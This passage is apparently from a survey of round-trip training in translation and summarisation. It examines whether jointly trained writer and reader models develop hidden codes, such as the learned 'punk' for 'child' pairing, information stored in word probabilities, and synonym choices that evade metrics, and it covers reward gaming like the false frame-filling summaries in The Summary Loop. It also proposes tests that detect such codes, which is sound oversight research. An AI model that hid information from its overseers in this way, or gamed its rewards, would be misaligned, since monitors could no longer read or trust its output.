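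The 2017 system corrupts the translations as well as the same-language practice sentences, so the noise reaches the middle text. It would scramble a code that depended on the order of neighbouring words. It would do much less to the support desk's code, since it removes "wants" from only one note in ten. Even when "wants" is missing, "The customer a refund" still reveals the original wording, because "is asking for" would nearly always leave at least one of its three words behind. The 2018 system corrupts only the practice sentences.

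### Retrieved documents and predicted instructions

A round trip can also work without a writer model. In *Pre-training via Paraphrasing*, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model called MARGE to reconstruct a document from related documents that people had already written. For a news story, these might be other reports from the same day, often in other languages. MARGE finds them by turning every document into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, which gives each pair a relevance score. The reader then generates the target document, attending more to documents with higher scores. Without further training, the model translated whole documents from German to English at 35.8 BLEU.

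In MARGE, the reconstruction loss trains the relevance scores together with the reader, so the reader's success affects which documents are chosen and how they are weighted, but never changes their words. Any hidden information would have to be carried by the choice of documents or by the scores. The scores depend on the target document and pass to the reader as continuous numbers, so in principle they could carry extra information, as pixel values did in CycleGAN. But there are very few scores, about two per target, because the average training batch on each processor has two related documents and two targets.

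In instruction back-translation, the writer is a model that produces instructions. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, wanted examples of instructions with good responses, and web pages already contain plenty of text that could serve as responses. They trained a model on a small set of human-made examples to predict the instruction from the response, then applied it to web text to produce a large set of candidate pairs. A second model, trained on the same examples to predict the response from the instruction, rated each pair out of 5, and only pairs that scored 5 went into the final training set. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), which builds on both steps, notes that the filtering was critical to the gains.

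Here the web text is the input, the predicted instruction is the middle text, and the final model is the reader. A filter can act as a reward if the writer is then trained on the texts that pass it. The ratings here measure the quality of a pair rather than how closely the reader could reproduce the web page, and they are not used to train the model that predicted the instructions. Filtering by how closely the reader reproduces the page, and then retraining the writer on the instructions that pass, would restore the missing term in the gradient.

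### Noise as a label

Adding noise to back-translations improves the reader, which might suggest that the noise removes something harmful from the middle text. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of producing the synthetic sentences. Beam search, the usual method, looks for the most probable translation, while sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The paper also tested beam output with a tenth of the words deleted, another tenth blanked out, and the rest slightly shuffled.

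With 24 million synthetic pairs added to 5.2 million human ones, English-to-German models averaged 31.78 BLEU using back-translations from beam search, 33.51 using sampling and 33.43 using noised beam output. Sampling and noise scored higher despite some visibly worse back-translations, including a sampled sentence that began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the original. With only 80,000 human pairs, beam search beat sampling, probably because the writer was already so poor.

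Edunov and colleagues attributed the improvement to variety, since beam search produces very regular sentences. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, suspected that the noise helped mainly by letting the reader identify which sentences were synthetic. To test this, they put a special tag at the start of each back-translation instead of adding noise.

| English-to-German training data | Average BLEU |
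|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 32.05 |
| With plain back-translations | 33.12 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.70 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.83 |
| With noised and tagged back-translations | 34.52 |
| Noise on all source sentences, no tag | 32.07 |
| Noise on all source sentences, tag on back-translations | 33.53 |

The tag worked as well as the noise, and using both gave no further improvement. The last two rows are the most convincing evidence. When the human sentences also had noise, noise no longer distinguished the synthetic ones, and adding a tag improved the score by 1.46 points. When Caswell and colleagues trained on back-translations alone, with no human pairs to distinguish them from, noise lowered the score from 31.20 to 30.28.

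A tag removes no information from the middle text, so the gain from noise is not evidence that noise had been breaking up a code. Improving translation can even conflict with preventing hidden information. A tag lets the reader keep separate habits for synthetic text, including any that depend on quirks of the writer. This helps translation because those habits then interfere less with ordinary sentences. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project covering 200 languages, gave each of its three sources of additional training data its own tag.

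### What the reader picks up anyway

Even when a writer has no incentive to use a code, its output contains patterns, and a reader will learn any that help it reconstruct the original text. Edunov and colleagues found signs of this in the training loss, which they report as perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. After five passes through the data, the reader's perplexity on beam-search pairs had fallen below 2, and these pairs were much easier to fit than human translations. Yet the machine-made sentences didn't look unusual to a simple language model, which gave them a perplexity of 72, compared with 75 for human sentences.

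A hidden code would produce text that looks normal but is unusually easy to decode. A more ordinary explanation is that machine translations follow the original closely, while human translators rephrase. The human pairs also contained different sentences from a different mix of sources, so part of the gap may come from those differences.

*Tagged Back-translation Revisited* (Marie, Rubino and Fujita, 2020) measured the effect on the finished translator. Translation test sets mix sentences originally written in the source language with sentences that human translators produced. Adding 25 million untagged back-translations generally raised scores on the translated sentences, by up to 10.4 BLEU, and lowered them on the original ones, by up to 12.1. When the back-translations were tagged, the set that had lost 12.1 points gained 1.5. Tagging original sentences at test time lowered scores by 2.0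 to 11.1 points, so the reader had learned to treat tagged text differently. With only 200,000 human-translated pairs, back-translation helped on both kinds of sentence and the tag made little difference.

The reader had clearly learned regularities of translated text, but its gain on human translations suggests that these were not a private code. Human translators had no contact with the writer, so the regularities must be ones that people and machines share, such as shorter sentences and plainer vocabulary. The size of the loss is also in dispute. Edunov, Ott, Ranzato and colleagues (2019), in *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation*, had professional translators judge the output and found that back-translation improved it for both kinds of sentence. They argue that BLEU is misleading on original text because its reference answers are themselves translations.

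Neither Marie and colleagues nor Caswell and colleagues tested whether particular wordings had come to stand for particular inputs. A researcher could test this by rewording the back-translations without changing their meaning, then comparing how much worse the reader gets at recovering the originals with how much worse a translator gets if it never trained on that writer's output.

The test would be most useful for systems in which two models take turns training on each other's output, because they could strengthen an accidental link without any reward. German distinguishes a male customer (Kunde) from a female one (Kundin), and English does not. Suppose both are equally common, and a German-to-English model happens to write "wants" for 55% of the men and 45% of the women, and "is asking for" otherwise. An English-to-German model trained on its output will give Kunde a probability of 55%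 when the English sentence contains "wants". Then the roles swap, and the English-to-German model translates ordinary English sentences in which the two wordings are equally common.

If the English-to-German model samples, 55% of the "wants" sentences become Kunde, and the next German-to-English model learns the same slight preference. If it always picks the likelier word, every "wants" becomes Kunde and every "is asking for" becomes Kundin, so the next German-to-English model learns a perfect code for the customer's sex. Each model has only imitated the other's output, but always picking the likelier word has made a slight preference absolute. Both neural systems built by Lample and colleagues choose words this way.

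Real training is much messier than this example, because other words also affect the choice and may outweigh a slight lean, and human translations in the mixture would pull both models back towards ordinary usage. But accidental pairings do persist. In 2018, Lample and colleagues also built a phrase-based translator, an older statistical kind, starting from an inferred dictionary. The French word "langue" can mean either "language" or "tongue", and this dictionary gave "language" a probability of 0.92 and "tongue" 0.0005. After four rounds of back-translation, the system still wrote that a protein in ice cream reacted "with the language". Since "language" translates back to "langue", the round trip did not push the system to correct the mistake. This error is easy to see, unlike a code, but a hidden link that survived the return trip would go uncorrected for the same reason.

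Caswell and colleagues ran a limited test of repeated rounds of back-translation on English and Romanian. Plain back-translation gained nothing from repetition, while the tagged version gained 0.7 BLEU and the noised version gained 1.0. They suggest that the plain version cannot separate better translations from the writer's biases, but warn against reading much into such small differences.

Edunov and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a plan to train the back-translation model to produce the sentences that most help the final translator. This would put the missing term back into the gradient and reward the writer for adapting to the reader.

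## Translators rewarded through a second translator

Before Edunov and colleagues described that plan in 2018, Xia, He and colleagues had already built a system that rewarded the writer for its reader's success. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016), they trained an English-to-French translator and a French-to-English translator together, and rewarded each one when the other could recover the original sentence from its translation.

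### Dual learning

One round of training starts from an English sentence s and has five steps:

1. The English-to-French translator, here the writer, produces two candidate translations.
2. A French language model, which stays fixed, gives each candidate a score r₁ for how natural it is.
3. The French-to-English translator, here the reader, gives a score r₂, the log-probability of s given the candidate.
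4. The candidate's reward is r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂.
5. The writer's parameters move to make high-reward candidates more probable, and the reader's parameters move to make s more probable.

The next round starts from a French sentence, with the roles reversed. Step 5 includes the gradient term that back-translation drops, so a wording can become more common only because it helps the reader.

The language model is meant to keep the French natural, but it can't check whether the French is correct because it has no access to the English. Xia and colleagues also gave it very little weight, setting α to 0.005. A gain of 1 in r₂ therefore made up for a loss of up to 199 in r₁. For comparison, a fluent sentence of 25 words might have a log-probability of only about −100. Human translations probably did more to keep the system translating properly, at least early on. They made up half of each batch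 at the start, and their share shrank to zero as training went on.

These are the BLEU scores for models that started from 1.2 million human-translated pairs:

| | Before dual learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.32 | 28.73 |
| French to English | 22.27 | 27.50 |
| English to French and back | 28.28 | 48.94 |
| French to English and back | 32.63 | 50.38 |

Back-translation from the same starting point reached only 25.63 and 23.24 in the two directions. But round-trip scores rose by about 20 points, while scores for translation itself rose by 3 to 5. Some of that difference is expected, because training rewarded reconstruction directly and a round trip benefits from improvements in both translators.

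More literal translation may explain another part of it, judging by an example in the paper. An English sentence begins "The majority of the growth". Before dual learning, the French version began "La plus grande partie", which was translated back as "Most". Afterwards it began "La majorité", which was translated back as "The majority". Both French versions are correct, but "La majorité" makes the original English phrase easier to guess. This is not a hidden code, because a bilingual person would make the same guess.

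Another example is harder to classify. The French "Il précise que" became "He states that" and was translated back as "Il précise que", although "states" could just as well have come from "déclare" or "affirme". If the first translator regularly used "states" only for "précise", that would be a hidden code. One sentence can't establish such a pattern, and Xia and colleagues don't report testing for one.

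### From French to German by way of English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which one translator turns a French image caption into English and another turns that English into German. Their dataset has captions in all three languages for about 30,000 photographs, so they could track how the English changed by scoring both it and the German against captions written by people. The goal is a German caption with the same meaning as the French one, so this isn't strictly a round trip, but the first translator has the same incentive as in round-trip training.

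Both translators were small recurrent networks that had learned from TED talks. The writer's reward was the log-probability that the reader assigned to the correct German caption, and the reader trained on the English that the writer produced. The basic version did not reward the writer for producing text that resembled ordinary English.

The messages soon grew very long, because the writer had no reason to stop and tended to repeat the same word. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each message at the length of the French caption. The table gives BLEU scores with the cap in place. (The language model in the last two rows is the one they trained on the most text.)

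| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image model | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with language model and image model | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Training both translators without a constraint raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. Training only the translator that reads the English raised the German score by 6 points and left the English unchanged.

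The drifted English was often close to gibberish. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times, but the reader still produced the German word for "man". In one run, the writer used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the translators must have learned the pairing during the game. This is a code because the reader relied on a meaning that "punk" does not have in English, though anyone who compared the captions with the photographs would notice it.

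#### What each constraint restored

The language-model constraint adds the log-probability of the English message to the writer's reward. It helped restore grammar much more than meaning. Lee and colleagues measured how often the writer produced the words in English reference translations of TED talks. With the constraint, the share rose from 22% to 55% for "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". Nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%) barely changed, and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The writer also scattered quotation marks through its captions because they are common in language models' training text.

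The English score also depended on the choice of language model. A model trained on Wikipedia articles brought it back to 21.63, and one trained on image captions brought it to 25.05.

The image constraint uses a fixed model that matches captions to photographs, and rewards the writer when its English leads that model to the right picture. Because the model never adapts to the writer, a private meaning for "punk" doesn't help it find the picture. Adding the image constraint to the language model raised nouns to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%, and Lee and colleagues found no swapped words like "punk" in those runs. On its own, the image constraint restored little English, which makes sense because correct nouns can identify a photograph without any grammar.

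Both constraints also improved the German translations, so the English did not have to drift for the score to rise. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by narrowing the range of languages the two translators have to search. A private language that emerges from training may work poorly even for the two translators that use it.

### Repeated imitation

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) begins with a toy game. The writer describes an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and every value has its own correct word. The reader has to recover the properties. After ordinary joint training, the reader recovered more properties than the writer had named correctly, so some of the wrong words still conveyed the right values. In one case, the word for a neighbouring value gradually replaced the correct one.

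Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, alternates between solving the task and imitation:

1. Copy the current writer and reader. The copy of the writer is called the teacher, and the original is the student.
2. Train the copies together on the task for a few thousand steps, during which the teacher may drift.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student to imitate them for a short time.
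4. Let the reader adapt to the student, then start again.

The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with little time learns regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so the short imitation phase should remove much of the teacher's drift.

Lu and colleagues tested this on the French-English-German game. They replaced reinforcement learning with an approximation that passes a gradient from the reader back through the word choices, so the writer received a training signal for each word, much as CycleGAN's writer did for each pixel. They also measured how often a separate image-matching model, given only the English, picked the right photograph out of 20.

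| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Both, no constraint | 27.11 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Length cap | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

The last column is the closest these translation experiments come to comparing the reader with an outsider. In the unconstrained run, the reader's German improved while the outside model's accuracy fell by more than half. A private code would produce this combination, but it is not a proper steganographic gap, because the two models were doing different tasks and the reader also improved, to 22.02, when the writer stayed frozen.

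The length cap prevented waste and also helped the outside model, which did nearly twice as well with the capped messages. The English BLEU score improved too, but that proves little because BLEU automatically penalises overlong text. The English was still strange, with words almost as improbable under a language model as they were without the cap.

Seeded iterated learning preserved the English on average and gave the best German. Averages can hide local damage, though. In one sample, a man climbing a rock wall became "a man that the datawall of the datad", even though the method's English was more probable under a language model, on average, than it had been before the game. (The starting translator had called him "a man named after a rock man", so the competition wasn't stiff.)

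Lu and colleagues also tried stopping the imitation phases partway through and continuing with ordinary joint training. The English score immediately dropped sharply, while the German score kept rising. So the imitation phases limit drift but don't remove the incentive for it.

They also tried a KL penalty on divergence from a language model trained on English captions. It did worse than no constraint at all, which they attributed to the part of the penalty that rewards varied output. Keeping only the part that rewards probable English did better, but still allowed more drift than seeded iterated learning.

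In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report weaknesses in the two best methods in the table. They found that training with human translations mixed in can collapse late in the run, and that seeded iterated learning leaves the writer worse at predicting human-written text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

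### Round trips for low-resource languages

Attia and Fikri started from much better translators, two of the No Language Left Behind (NLLB) models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each translates among 200 languages, so a single model handled both directions. For each of 6,000 English sentences, the model sampled four translations into the other language and then four English back-translations of each. The reward was the chrF++ score of the recovered English against the original.

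The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others from the same group. If R is an output's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest become less so. The KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.04.

Attia and Fikri scored the forward translations, from English into each language, against human ones. The averages here come from the rows above them.

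| chrF++ of forward translation | 600M before | 600M after | 1.3B before | 1.3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 26.01 | 28.73 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 24.73 | 26.66 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 50.10 | 55.16 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 49.41 | 50.76 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 18.24 | 22.97 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 44.31 | 44.77 |
| Average | 33.46 | 36.49 | 35.47 | 38.18 |

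Every score went up, whereas the English in the 2019 game got worse. Some individual translations improved a lot. Before training, the 1.3B model turned a sentence about a country separated from the speaker's by only two others into an unrelated Friulian quotation from a minister. After training, it translated the sentence closely. The fluency check described earlier is consistent with these improvements. Changes in average log-probability ranged from −0.04 in Bhojpuri to 1.09 in Dyula.

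#### Does the forward translation receive any reward?

Attia and Fikri write that "the model is trained on the back-translation phase". Taken literally, this means that the Wolof sentence is the prompt and the English back-translation is the output, so GRPO adjusts only the probability of the English. If the four back-translations of one Wolof sentence form a group, the quality of the Wolof also cancels out, because all four share it. Other passages describe a reward for the whole round trip, and the paper's general GRPO formula does not specify which translation is the output.

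The difference matters for hidden codes. On the literal reading, the gradient lacks the writer's term, as in ordinary back-translation, so no Wolof wording becomes more common because it helped the reader. The Wolof would still change through the shared parameters, as in the systems built by Lample and colleagues.

One of the paper's baselines makes this reading plausible. Attia and Fikri also trained the models to predict the original sentence from the middle text with an ordinary prediction loss, which doesn't reward the forward translation. Forward scores still rose by 1.7 points on average for both model sizes, more than half of the 3.0 and 2.7 points gained with reinforcement learning, so much of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on rewarding the forward translation.

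If the gradient reaches the forward translation, the model that writes it has an incentive to use a hidden code, and the published scores can't show whether it does. Comparing its output with human translations catches wrong or garbled text, but not a code carried by choices between two equally good synonyms, because those choices match the human version about as often whether they are random or coded. Fluency models can't detect such a code either.

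The scores for the recovered English have a different limitation, because the trained model did the back-translating itself. Attia and Fikri used BERTScore, which compares words through a language model's internal representations, to measure how close the recovered English was in meaning to the original. The score improved in five of six languages, and by the most in Dyula, from 0.40 to 0.56. An independent translation of the same Dyula sentences would have shown how much of that improvement depended on the model translating its own output.

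#### The collapse with BLEURT

The improvement depended on the reward. Averaged over six combinations of model and language, rewarding chrF++ improved the forward translations by 2.47 points, rewarding BLEU by 1.60, and rewarding a mixture of the two by 2.41. Attia and Fikri attribute the advantage of chrF++ to the partial credit it gives for matching pieces of words, which helps when few whole words match.

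They also tried BLEURT, the learned metric from the earlier hotel example. The 600M model translated English into Central Aymara and back, and BLEURT compared the recovered English with the original. Training quickly became unstable. BLEURT scores rose while the chrF++ scores of the Aymara translations collapsed.

As with the hotel sentence, the problem here is a bad score rather than a hidden code. The reason the Aymara collapsed is less obvious. If training adjusted only the English output, as a literal reading suggests, the damage to the Aymara may have been a side effect of the shared parameters.

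### Larger models, exact words and copying

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) clearly rewards the forward translation. It starts from Seed-X-7B-Instruct, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter translation model. The model samples several translations of each sentence and then translates them back. Each forward translation earns a reward based on how closely its back-translation matches the original, measured by BLEU, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring translations more probable.

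Across 756 pairings of 28 languages, average BLEU against human translations rose from 28.8 to 30.3, and COMET, a learned metric, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. Human graders gave the trained model 3.67 out of 4 on a harder set of texts, level with GPT-4o (3.66) and ahead of Google Translate (3.44). They did not grade the model as it was before training, so their scores don't measure the effect of round-trip training.

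She and her colleagues discuss a central problem with the incentive. Suppose an English sentence about a quick brown fox is translated into German with the word "schnelle", and comes back with "fast" in place of "quick". The score drops even though the German is correct. They attribute the drop to a weak reader, but "schnelle" covers both English words, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

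A reward that counts exact words therefore encourages the writer to convey which English synonym was in the original, a detail that a good translation can leave out. German has other words for "fast", such as "flink" and "rasch", and a writer could learn to use one of them only for "quick". This is the same problem as at the support desk, with English synonyms in place of customer types. She and colleagues report no test for such pairings.

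An example from She and colleagues shows how strong the pressure can be. The model produced two Chinese translations of a sentence about the West losing touch with its Greek roots as knowledge of Greek declined. They scored 45.85 and 28.65 BLEU against a human translation, and their back-translations scored 82.07 and 16.11, respectively. The lower-scoring back-translation says that "understanding of the Greek language gradually fades", which is close to the original in meaning but shares few of its words. The researchers read the low score as a sign of poor translation, but much of it looks like a penalty for paraphrase.

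In their mathematics experiments, they hide one number in a problem and have the model recover it from the rest of the problem and the proposed answer, rather than recover the whole input. This leaves much less room for a code, because the model only has to recover a single value and already has everything else. In translation, it has to recover the full sentence in its original words.

#### Checks for copying

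She and colleagues report no specific check for text left untranslated, although the rise in BLEU against human translations makes widespread copying unlikely.

In *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning*, Cheng, She and colleagues (2026) train models on whole documents. Before scoring, they filter out translations with copied text or what they call local language drift. They then reward the remaining translations for fluency and for how well the source can be reconstructed from them.

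Cheng and colleagues also devised a test of how much information a translation loses. It measures how much worse a language model performs on a document that has been translated and translated back than on the original. This is more demanding than a fluency check. But if the trained model does the back-translation, a hidden code in the translation would help it pass, because the test evaluates only the final text and not the intermediate translation.

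The most detailed checks come from Liu and colleagues, whose models had learned to repeat the source. Their remedies would also apply to a round trip. A program identifies the language of each translation, and the wrong language gets the lowest score. Another measure matches words in the source with words in the translation and penalises missing and extra ones. The language identifier alone did poorly on sentences that mixed two languages, so the team added a tool that finds the foreign stretches and masks them before scoring. These checks make it hard to copy or pad, but they wouldn't stop a writer from choosing "flink" over "schnell", since both are German and both match "quick".

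### Why the English drifted in 2019 and later translations did not visibly do so

No published experiment has changed the 2019 game step by step until it resembled the 2026 runs, so what follows is inference.

Whether the writer was rewarded can't fully explain the difference in results. Lee and colleagues rewarded the writer and Attia and Fikri perhaps did not, but She and colleagues also rewarded it, and their translations still moved closer to human ones.

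A more general difference is that the translators in the 2019 game started out weaker than NLLB and Seed-X, which could already translate well. The 2019 translators had been trained on TED talks and then had to handle image captions. Together they scored only 16.30 BLEU in German, so almost any convention that worked would have been an improvement. When the second translator has already learned ordinary usage well, a strange word in the intermediate text usually makes the reconstruction worse at first, so the first translator is less likely to find a private meaning that increases the reward.

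The later runs also used much smaller updates. Lee and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.001, while Attia and Fikri used 0.000002 and She and colleagues used 0.000001. Learning rates for such different networks aren't directly comparable, but rates 500 to 1,000 times lower probably kept the later models closer to where they started.

The setups also differed in what the writer had to stay close to. The unconstrained writer of 2019 had nothing to stay close to, and even received a small bonus for varying its output. Adding a language model discouraged text that was unlike English, but "punk" is an English word. The KL penalty that Attia and Fikri used compares the model with a reference translator, whose probabilities depend on the source sentence. Such a reference would make "punk" a very improbable translation of the French for "child", so the penalty for using it would be large.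 Their settings also list a reference update every 16 steps. If that means replacing the reference with the current model, the penalty limits how fast the model can drift but not how far.

These differences help explain the absence of words like "punk" and "datawall". They give less reason to rule out pairings such as "flink" for "quick", which involve small changes between ordinary words and which the exact-word reward still favours. Checking for such pairings would take little extra work, because the model from before training can serve as the sentinel in the test that Anwar and colleagues proposed. If the trained model recovers the original English synonyms from the new translations much more often than the earlier model, and this advantage shrinks when the translations come from another translator, the writer and reader have probably developed a code.

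## Summaries trained so that the original can be rebuilt

Unlike a translation, which can in principle carry everything in the original, a summary leaves things out on purpose. A reader that has to rebuild the whole document from a summary will therefore always lack some information. Summarise-then-expand training rewards the writer for reducing how much the reader lacks, and researchers hope the writer will do this by including what matters most.

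### A hiding place in the word probabilities

Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, built an early system of this kind from three networks. A generator (the writer) turns the first sentence of a news article into something like a headline. A reconstructor (the reader) is trained to recover the sentence from that output. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from real headlines, an idea they took partly from CycleGAN. They added the discriminator because they thought it "very possible" that the output would otherwise be readable only by the reconstructor.

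A network that writes text assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, here 15,000 words, before one is selected. The easiest design skips the selection and gives the reader network the full list of probabilities for each position. Everything then stays continuous, so ordinary gradients can pass from the reader to the writer. Wang and Lee report in a footnote that when they did this, the writer learned to store information about the input in the probabilities, and it became difficult to sample meaningful sentences from them.

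The footnote gives no measurements, but the mechanism is simple. A person reading the most likely word at each position sees "police" whether the generator gives it a probability of 0.62 or 0.63. The reader model receives the probability itself, so it can learn to treat the two values as different messages. Because the 15,000 probabilities at each position must add up to 1, the generator can adjust 14,999 of them freely. These numbers can carry hidden information, as the faint pixel values in CycleGAN's maps do.

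Wang and Lee's solution was to sample one word at each position and show the reader only that word. Moving a probability from 0.62 to 0.63 now changes what the reader sees about once in a hundred samples, so such small differences are nearly useless for passing information. Each choice among 15,000 words carries at most 13.9 bits (log₂ 15,000), which limits an eight-word headline to 111 bits. Most of that capacity is needed to make the headline sensible for the article. Sampling keeps the model from hiding information in the probabilities but doesn't prevent a code like the support desk's.

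It also blocks the gradient, so Wang and Lee trained the generator by reinforcement learning. Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2019) kept a gradient in *SEQ³*. They considered giving the reader a blend of word vectors, weighted by probability, but noted that the two networks could then communicate in continuous values. In their system, the writer instead picks a single word at each step and passes it to the reader, and the system computes the gradient as if the writer had passed on a blend. The writer therefore gets a training signal for each word, as in the French-English-German game of Lu and colleagues, but can't send continuous values to the reader. The same signal would presumably also help it learn a code made of word choices.

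### What kept the summaries readable

Both systems train the reader together with the writer, so something else has to keep the text in ordinary English. Wang and Lee used the discriminator for this and had to balance it against the reconstruction loss. The output stopped resembling human sentences when they gave reconstruction too much weight, and it sometimes had nothing to do with the input when they gave it too little.

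SEQ³ has no discriminator. It adds three other terms to the reconstruction loss:

- A language-model prior penalises the writer when its word probabilities diverge from those of a model trained on news sentences.
- A topic loss compares the average word vector of the summary with that of the original, in which rare words count for more.
- A length penalty trains the writer to stop at a target length, which the system draws at random for each sentence. The writer also receives a countdown of the words it has left.

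Both teams tested on Gigaword, a collection of news sentences with their headlines. They reported ROUGE scores, which measure how much a summary overlaps with the human headline. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
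|---|---|---|---|
| First eight words of the sentence | 21.86 | 7.66 | 20.45 |
| Wang and Lee, before joint training | 21.26 | 5.60 | 18.89 |
| Wang and Lee, after joint training | 28.11 | 9.97 | 25.41 |
| SEQ³ | 25.39 | 8.21 | 22.68 |
| SEQ³ without language-model prior | 24.48 | 6.68 | 21.79 |
| SEQ³ without topic loss | 3.89 | 0.1 | 3.75 |
| Wang and Lee's generator, trained on 3.8 million sentence-headline pairs | 33.19 | 14.21 | 30.50 |

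Wang and Lee did not publish a run without the discriminator, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it and how much from reconstruction. When they trained the discriminator on summaries from a different news collection, ROUGE-2 still rose, from 6.28 to 9.09. That partly answers an objection from Baziotis and colleagues, who call the main result weakly supervised because the discriminator had seen the headlines of the articles in the training set.

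In SEQ³, the language-model prior matters more for word order than for word choice: removing it lowered ROUGE-2 by 1.53 points and ROUGE-1 by only 0.91. Removing the topic loss brought the scores close to zero. Baziotis and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of sampled words early in training, when the topic loss helps training get started by pushing the summariser towards relevant words. A summariser that had developed a private code would also score close to zero, since its words would rarely match those in a headline. But they report that the run failed to converge, and training could have converged if the summariser had found a working code.

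ROUGE can't show whether a summary contains a code. A low score can result from a bad summary, a good paraphrase or a code, and a high score doesn't rule out a code because ROUGE, like BLEU, can't detect one carried by the choice of synonyms. Neither paper reports testing for a code by rewording the summaries or giving them to a reader that hadn't trained with the writer.

SEQ³ tends to copy the opening of its input. Given a long sentence about a football manager's resignation, it reproduced the first eleven words and then trailed off into "on knocked round". Baziotis and colleagues suspect that the reconstructor is responsible. It rebuilds the sentence one word at a time, each based on the last, so an early mistake spoils what follows and the opening words are the most useful to pass on. Copying hides nothing, and it does little harm on news because journalists put the main point first.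 Taking the first eight words of each sentence as the summary scored only 0.55 points lower than SEQ³ on ROUGE-2.

### Freezing the reader

In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) froze the reader while training the summarizer. Their system blanks out every occurrence of an article's 15 most characteristic words. The reader, called the coverage model, sees the summary and the blanked article and tries to fill in the missing words. They trained it beforehand, using the first 50 words of each article in place of a summary. A separate fluency model, also frozen, scores the writing. They say they froze both models because letting them change "could enable the models to coordinate and cheat".

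The coverage score subtracts what the reader can guess from the rest of the article:

coverage = share of blanks filled with the summary − share filled without it

This has the same form as the usable information that Anwar and colleagues later defined, except that it uses one fixed model instead of a family of decoders. The subtraction matters a lot because the coverage model could fill a third of the blanks without any summary.

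A frozen reader can't learn a code, but the writer still found ways to please it. Laban and colleagues had to penalise three of them:

- Repetition. Any repeated sequence of three words triggers the penalty.
- Unfinished sentences. The writer used up its word limit and stopped in the middle of a sentence.
- Frame filling. At one stage every summary had the form "X talks with Y about the Z", with names and keywords from the article in the slots. The summaries were often false, but they earned a small reward every time. The system now checks the last 100 summaries and applies the penalty if one word fills the same position in more than half of them.

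Each penalty is larger than any reward the fluency model normally gives, but 2% to 5% of the finished models' summaries still triggered each one.

In frame filling, a keyword helps the reader fill a blank whether or not the sentence around the keyword is true. In one published example, the article reports that religious weddings have gone out of fashion in Britain, but the summary describes couples as "opting for religious ceremonies". This false summary still supplies the missing word "religious", so the score doesn't detect the error. This isn't a hidden code, because an outsider could use the summary to fill the blank just as easily.

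The Summary Loop's summaries were shorter than human-written ones and scored higher on both automatic measures, averaging 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency, against 0.392 and 0.612. The paper's first author read 200 of them, without knowing which system had written each, and found that 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained a badly constructed sentence. The rates were 11% and 7% for an older system that had trained on human summaries and mostly copied from the article.

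### Shorter prompts for language models

Interest in this kind of training has since moved from writing headlines to shortening prompts. Companies pay for large language models by the token (a word or piece of a word), so a small model that shortens the input can save money. The model that reads the shortened text is now usually a language model that somebody else has already trained.

*CompLLM* (2025) calls compression into words hard and compression into vectors soft. Soft compression usually shrinks the input further, but *IterCOMP* (2026) notes that the vectors tend to work only with the model they were made for. In effect, soft compression deliberately opens the channel that Wang and Lee closed, and nobody expects to read the vectors that pass through it.

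Hard compression methods differ in how much freedom they give the compressor. The compressor in *EffComp* (2026) can only keep or drop whole sentences, and its reward depends on whether a language model then answers questions correctly. With ten sentences, the choice of which to keep conveys at most 10 bits, and every sentence that remains was written by a person. At the other extreme, *Dynamic Compressing Prompts for Efficient Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves fluency and grammar out of the reward, on the grounds that language models cope well with broken text.

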